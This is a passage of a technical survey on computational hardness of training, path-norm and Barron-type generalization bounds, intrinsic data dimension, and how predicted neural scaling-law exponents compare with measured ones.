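Some results cover every algorithm, but they rely on unproven assumptions from complexity theory. Grohs and Voigtlaender point out that fitting a fixed architecture to given examples can be NP-complete. In 2021, Goel, Klivans and colleagues proved that finding the best fit is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. No polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of these problems if P differs from NP, which is still unproven. The hardness result for step units that McDonald and Barron cite also requires the assumption that P differs from NP, or something stronger, because if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could fit the units with weights of limited precision. All of these results are about the worst possible data, and ordinary data may be much easier to fit.

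More precise claims about running time often rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier used it to show that brute-force training of shallow ReLU networks is essentially optimal. The running time of brute force has the input dimension in the exponent, so training faces a curse of dimensionality in computation time. Goel and colleagues used a stronger form of the hypothesis to show that the running time must grow exponentially with an inverse power of the permitted error.

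In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Both running-time bounds have therefore lost their support. The refutation doesn't provide a fast training algorithm or affect the NP-hardness results. Froese and colleagues also proved W[1]-hardness, a weaker form of hardness, which makes it unlikely that the exponent on the number of examples can be made independent of the number of inputs. The assumption behind this result followed from the refuted hypothesis but is weaker, so it remains open.

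The refutation is also consistent with the existence of one-way functions, which the hardness of learning general circuits depends on, and with the conjecture about noisy parities. Both require only that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and a 3-SAT algorithm can be faster than exponential but still far slower than polynomial.

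## Whether real tasks and trained networks fit these accounts

Barron-type guarantees start from a bound on the target's norm. Nobody can write down the function that maps a photograph to its label, so for a real task we would have to infer the norm from examples. No published estimate of the variation norm appears to exist for any image or language target. Scientific targets are a partial exception because an equation can supply a bound, as it does for electron wave functions. For other targets, the evidence is indirect and comes from the weights of trained networks, the geometry of the data, and how fast errors fall as networks and datasets grow.

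### Why examples do not determine the norm

Suppose we sample a function at 101 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1 and get zero every time. The function could be zero everywhere, with norm zero, or it could be a zigzag that rises to 0.001 between each pair of neighboring samples. The two never differ by more than 0.001, but the zigzag's slope changes add up to about 80. With two or more inputs, a single pyramid of height 0.001 in a gap between samples makes the norm infinite, so no finite set of examples can show that a target has a finite norm.

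Examples determine the smallest norm of any function that fits them, and this minimum never decreases as we add examples. For random labels of 1 and −1 on N inputs in the unit ball, the Rademacher bound from the previous section implies that it averages at least √N/(2√2), which is about 40 for 13,000 examples and 354 for a million. If the minimum for real labels levelled off far below that, it would be good evidence of a moderate norm. Steady growth would count against one. Mislabelled examples also increase the minimum, however, so an experiment should allow a small error in the fit.

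Even this number is hard to compute. Training with weight decay gives only an upper bound, because it may not reach the global minimum. A lower bound requires finding the hidden unit that correlates best with some weighting of the examples, and that search can be very hard, as in the parity example.

### The weights of trained networks

Researchers have measured the path norm, which is easy to compute from the weights and is an upper bound on the variation norm of the function the network computes. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended the path norm to networks with skip connections and max-pooling, and computed it for ResNets, a family of deep image classifiers, trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The paper's theorem bounds the gap between test and training loss by roughly 0.1 times the path norm,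 so the bound is informative only if the norm is below about 10.

For ResNet18, the norm was 1.3 × 10^30, equivalent to an average factor of about 47 for each of its 18 layers. For deeper ResNets, it overflowed 32-bit arithmetic. Repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining reduced the norm to about 10^17 after 19 rounds, and the pruned networks were more accurate than the original for the first 11 rounds. Several of the 30 orders of magnitude therefore contribute nothing to accuracy, but even after pruning the bound is about 10^16 times too large to be informative.

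The path norm adds up all paths as if they were active on the same input and none cancelled, so the function itself could have a far smaller norm. The figure of 10^30 makes this bound useless for ResNets, but it doesn't imply that classifying photographs requires an enormous norm.

The same problem had already appeared in much smaller networks. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) started training from weights 400 times smaller than usual, but the path-norm bound still became vacuous during the first pass through the data. Penalising the path norm helped only when the penalty was so strong that the guarantee was no better than guessing.

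A recent result for shallow networks is more encouraging. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 1s from 7s (13,007 images from the MNIST collection) and aeroplanes from cars (10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10). The networks had from 64 to 262,144 hidden units, or half that maximum for the photographs, and Lei and Xie repeated each run with five random seeds. They replaced the length of each unit's inner weight vector with its distance from its random starting value w_k(0):

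|v_1||w_1 − w_1(0)| + … + |v_n||w_n − w_n(0)|.

This sum hardly changed with the width. The resulting bound on the gap between test and training loss stayed below 1 in every setting, even for a network with more than 268 million parameters, and none of the earlier bounds in the comparison did. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, a bound must be below 1 to be informative at all.

The ordinary path norm is too large to give a useful bound here, even before training. With Lei and Xie's initialisation, it is about 1.6√n for n units, or 820 for the widest network. The corresponding bound for the digits rises above 1 before the network reaches 300 units.

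However, the distance from the starting point is not the variation norm of the learned function. If the sum stays constant as the network gets wider, and the outer weights keep their initial scale, an average unit moves 64 times less in the widest network than in the narrowest. The wide network then behaves much like a random-feature method. This helps explain why it doesn't overfit, but it isn't evidence that the network succeeds because its features are adjustable, or that the target has a small norm.

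### Data that fill few dimensions

The main rival explanation is about the inputs instead of the target. An ImageNet photograph has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, but random pixel values almost never look like a photograph. If real images lie on or near a curved surface of much lower dimension s, a network has to be accurate only there. (With a few hidden directions, by contrast, the inputs may fill the whole space and it is the target that ignores most of them.)

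One can approximate a function on such a surface by cutting the surface into nearly flat patches, describing each with s local coordinates, and using an ordinary s-dimensional approximation on each. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) gives the rates for deep ReLU networks and targets with β bounded derivatives. Up to logarithmic factors, a maximum error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−s/β) weights, and M examples give a squared error of order M^(−2β/(2β+s)). Neither exponent depends on the number of pixels, but the constants, which depend on the surface, still can.

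Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated s from the distances between each image and its k nearest neighbours. This works because doubling the radius around a point on an s-dimensional surface multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^s.

| Images | Pixel values | s from 3 neighbours | s from 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
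| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

In a check on dog pictures from an image generator with only ten free inputs, the method's estimates settled around 10.

Pope and colleagues also trained classifiers on generated pictures. The classifiers needed more examples when the number of free inputs rose from 16 to 128, but enlarging the pictures from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels made little difference. The enlargement only repeated existing pixels, which makes the second result less surprising. On real image sets, the number of examples needed mostly followed the estimated dimension, but some of the curves crossed, and the researchers concluded that dimension is not the only property that matters.

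The curse is still severe in these low dimensions if the target is only Lipschitz. Halving the squared error then takes 2^((s+2)/2) times as many examples, which is about 180 for s = 13, 16,000 for s = 26 and six million for s = 43. So low-dimensional data alone can't explain the success of neural networks on ImageNet. The target must also be smooth along the surface or have some other structure, such as a small norm.

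The two explanations are compatible, because low-dimensional data can also lower the variation norm. If the data lie on a flat set of dimension s, the norm is the same as for a function of s inputs. But when s = 26, halving the error for an arbitrary Lipschitz function still multiplies the required norm by about 12,000, by Bach's trade-off.

These estimates may be unreliable. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) studied modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where the data have no well-defined intrinsic dimension. The estimator still returned a plausible number when the data were slightly perturbed. The paper suggests checking in advance whether the distance ratios follow the distribution that the method assumes, and whether the estimate is stable when the scale changes. The image estimates look unreliable by the second check, because they nearly double between 3 and 20 neighbours.

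We can also measure s by clustering. If we represent data on an s-dimensional surface by k cluster centres, the mean squared distance to the nearest centre should fall like k^(−2/s). *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) found that power laws fit this decline well on its datasets, and compared the resulting estimates of dimension with neighbour-based estimates. A good fit supports a power law over the range tested, but data that don't lie on such a surface could also produce a power law.

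### From dimension to scaling exponents

The test loss of a neural network often falls like N^(−α) as the number of parameters N grows. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived α from the intrinsic dimension. With N parameters, a network can divide the surface into about N pieces of width N^(−1/s). A ReLU network is linear on each piece, so its error on a smooth target is proportional to the width squared, and its squared error is of order

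N^(−4/s).

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, has the same exponent once we subtract its minimum. Targets with special structure can be easier, so 4/s is a predicted lower bound on α.

To test this, they trained student networks to imitate random teacher networks that used between 2 and 19 inputs. With unlimited training data, 4/α closely matched the dimension measured in the students' last hidden layer. In another experiment, the teacher was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six. The measured dimension was about the sum of the two parts' dimensions, but the exponent depended only on the larger part, as compositional sparsity would suggest.

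A small image classifier on CIFAR-10 also fitted the formula well, but GPT-type language models did not. Their exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a dimension of 53 under the formula, while the measured dimension was above 90. These values still satisfy the inequality.

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved rates for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For a Lipschitz target on data of dimension s, the exponent is 2/s in model size and 2/(s+2) in the number of examples. They trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and synthetic children's stories. The measured exponents in dataset size were between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions, and the stories had the largest exponent, as predicted from their lower dimension. The prediction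 for model size was less accurate. Their estimated dimension of about 16 for web text gives an exponent of 0.13, but the measured exponent for GPT-type models is 0.076.

These tests are weak for text because estimates of its dimension vary widely. Havrilla and Liao found about 16 in the last layer of a small language model, whereas Sharma and Kaplan found more than 90 in a model of similar size, and only about 7 within a single passage. Sharma and Kaplan considered their method reliable only up to about 20. Because the dimension is so uncertain, and the formula can be 2/s or 4/s depending on the assumed smoothness, getting a value near 0.1 is not a demanding test. Both studies also measured the dimension inside trained networks, so the result depends on the network as well as the data.

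In particle physics, nobody has to estimate the dimension, because the probability of a collision with n_f outgoing particles depends on exactly 3n_f − 4 variables, or eight for four particles. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) uses this known dimension to study networks that predict such collisions. According to the paper, the dimension-based formula should underestimate the true exponent, particularly for dataset size, because networks can capture some of the curvature around each data point.

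### Both predictions against the measurements

For the squared error, Barron-type bounds predict an exponent of about 1 in model size and about 1/2 in the number of examples, with only the constant depending on the data. If the intrinsic dimension determines the rate, the exponents should vary with the data.

| Prediction or measurement | Exponent in model size | Exponent in examples |
|---|---|---|
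| Predicted from a bounded variation norm | about 1 | about 0.5 |
| Predicted for a Lipschitz target, s = 16 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Predicted for a Lipschitz target, s = 43 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Measured on image classifiers, 2019 | about 0.5 | |
| Measured on GPT-type language models, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Measured on Chinchilla language models, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Measured by Havrilla and Liao | | 0.10 to 0.15 |

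All the measured exponents are smaller than the Barron-type ones. This doesn't prove that the norms are infinite, because a bound of C²/n doesn't constrain the error until n is large compared with C², but it is evidence against moderate norms. If the best shallow network with n units, each at most 1 in size, had a squared error of n^(−0.076) for all n up to 10^8, the error at 10^8 units would be about 0.25. C would then have to be at least about 5,000.

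The differences between the measured rows support the intrinsic-dimension account less than they seem to. Two families of language models both learned from large collections of text, yet the formula s = 2/α gives a dimension of 26 for the GPT models and 6 for the other family. Text itself did not change that much in the two years between them. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which applies this formula to published exponents from four domains, attributes the low GPT exponent to training large models on too little data. It treats its dimensions as order-of-magnitude estimates, since a measured exponent reflects the combined effects of approximation, optimisation and coverage of the data.

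The noise floor alone could produce a gap of this size. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss levels off above zero. Suppose the loss is 1.7 + 400/N^0.34, close to the formula Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla models. Between 10^8 and 10^10 parameters, it falls from 2.46 to 1.86. Fitting a power law to these two values without subtracting the 1.7 gives an exponent of about 0.06 instead of 0.34.

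Optimisation is harder to correct for. Sharma and Kaplan's teacher networks had two hidden layers of 600 units and about 374,000 parameters. A student of that size could copy its teacher exactly, so the power law describes the error that training reaches over a limited range of sizes, not the smallest achievable error at every size. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) varied model size and dataset size separately, and the two experiments gave different estimates of the same underlying quantity.

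Most of these measurements also come from deep networks, while the Barron-type exponents are for shallow ones. Deep networks can in principle double the classical exponent for Lipschitz targets, so a measured exponent could correspond to twice the dimension that the classical exponent would imply.

Some apparent confirmations fit both accounts. Havrilla and Liao predict the exponent in dataset size from α, the exponent in model size, using the formula α/(1 + α). This gives 0.25 for Chinchilla, compared with the measured 0.28, and 0.07 for the GPT-type models, compared with 0.095. But Barron's exponents of 1 and 1/2 satisfy the same formula, which only expresses the balance between approximation error and estimation error. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) reports that merging image classes into broader ones left the exponent in dataset size unchanged. That result is consistent with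 both a fixed exponent and one that depends only on the inputs.

Some explanations use neither norms nor surfaces. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponents for language from two statistical properties of text. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents are the same for all data and only the coefficients change, as in Barron's theory, though the exponents have different values from Barron's. It attributes an exponent of 1/3, for the part of the loss caused by imperfect training, to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. However, the fitted exponent in *Symmetry without a manifold* changed by half as the size of the addition problem changed.

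A sharper experiment would train shallow networks on noise-free targets and vary the input dimension and the target's norm separately. The teacher–student experiments come closest, but they don't fully separate the two effects, because a random teacher with more inputs can also have a different norm.
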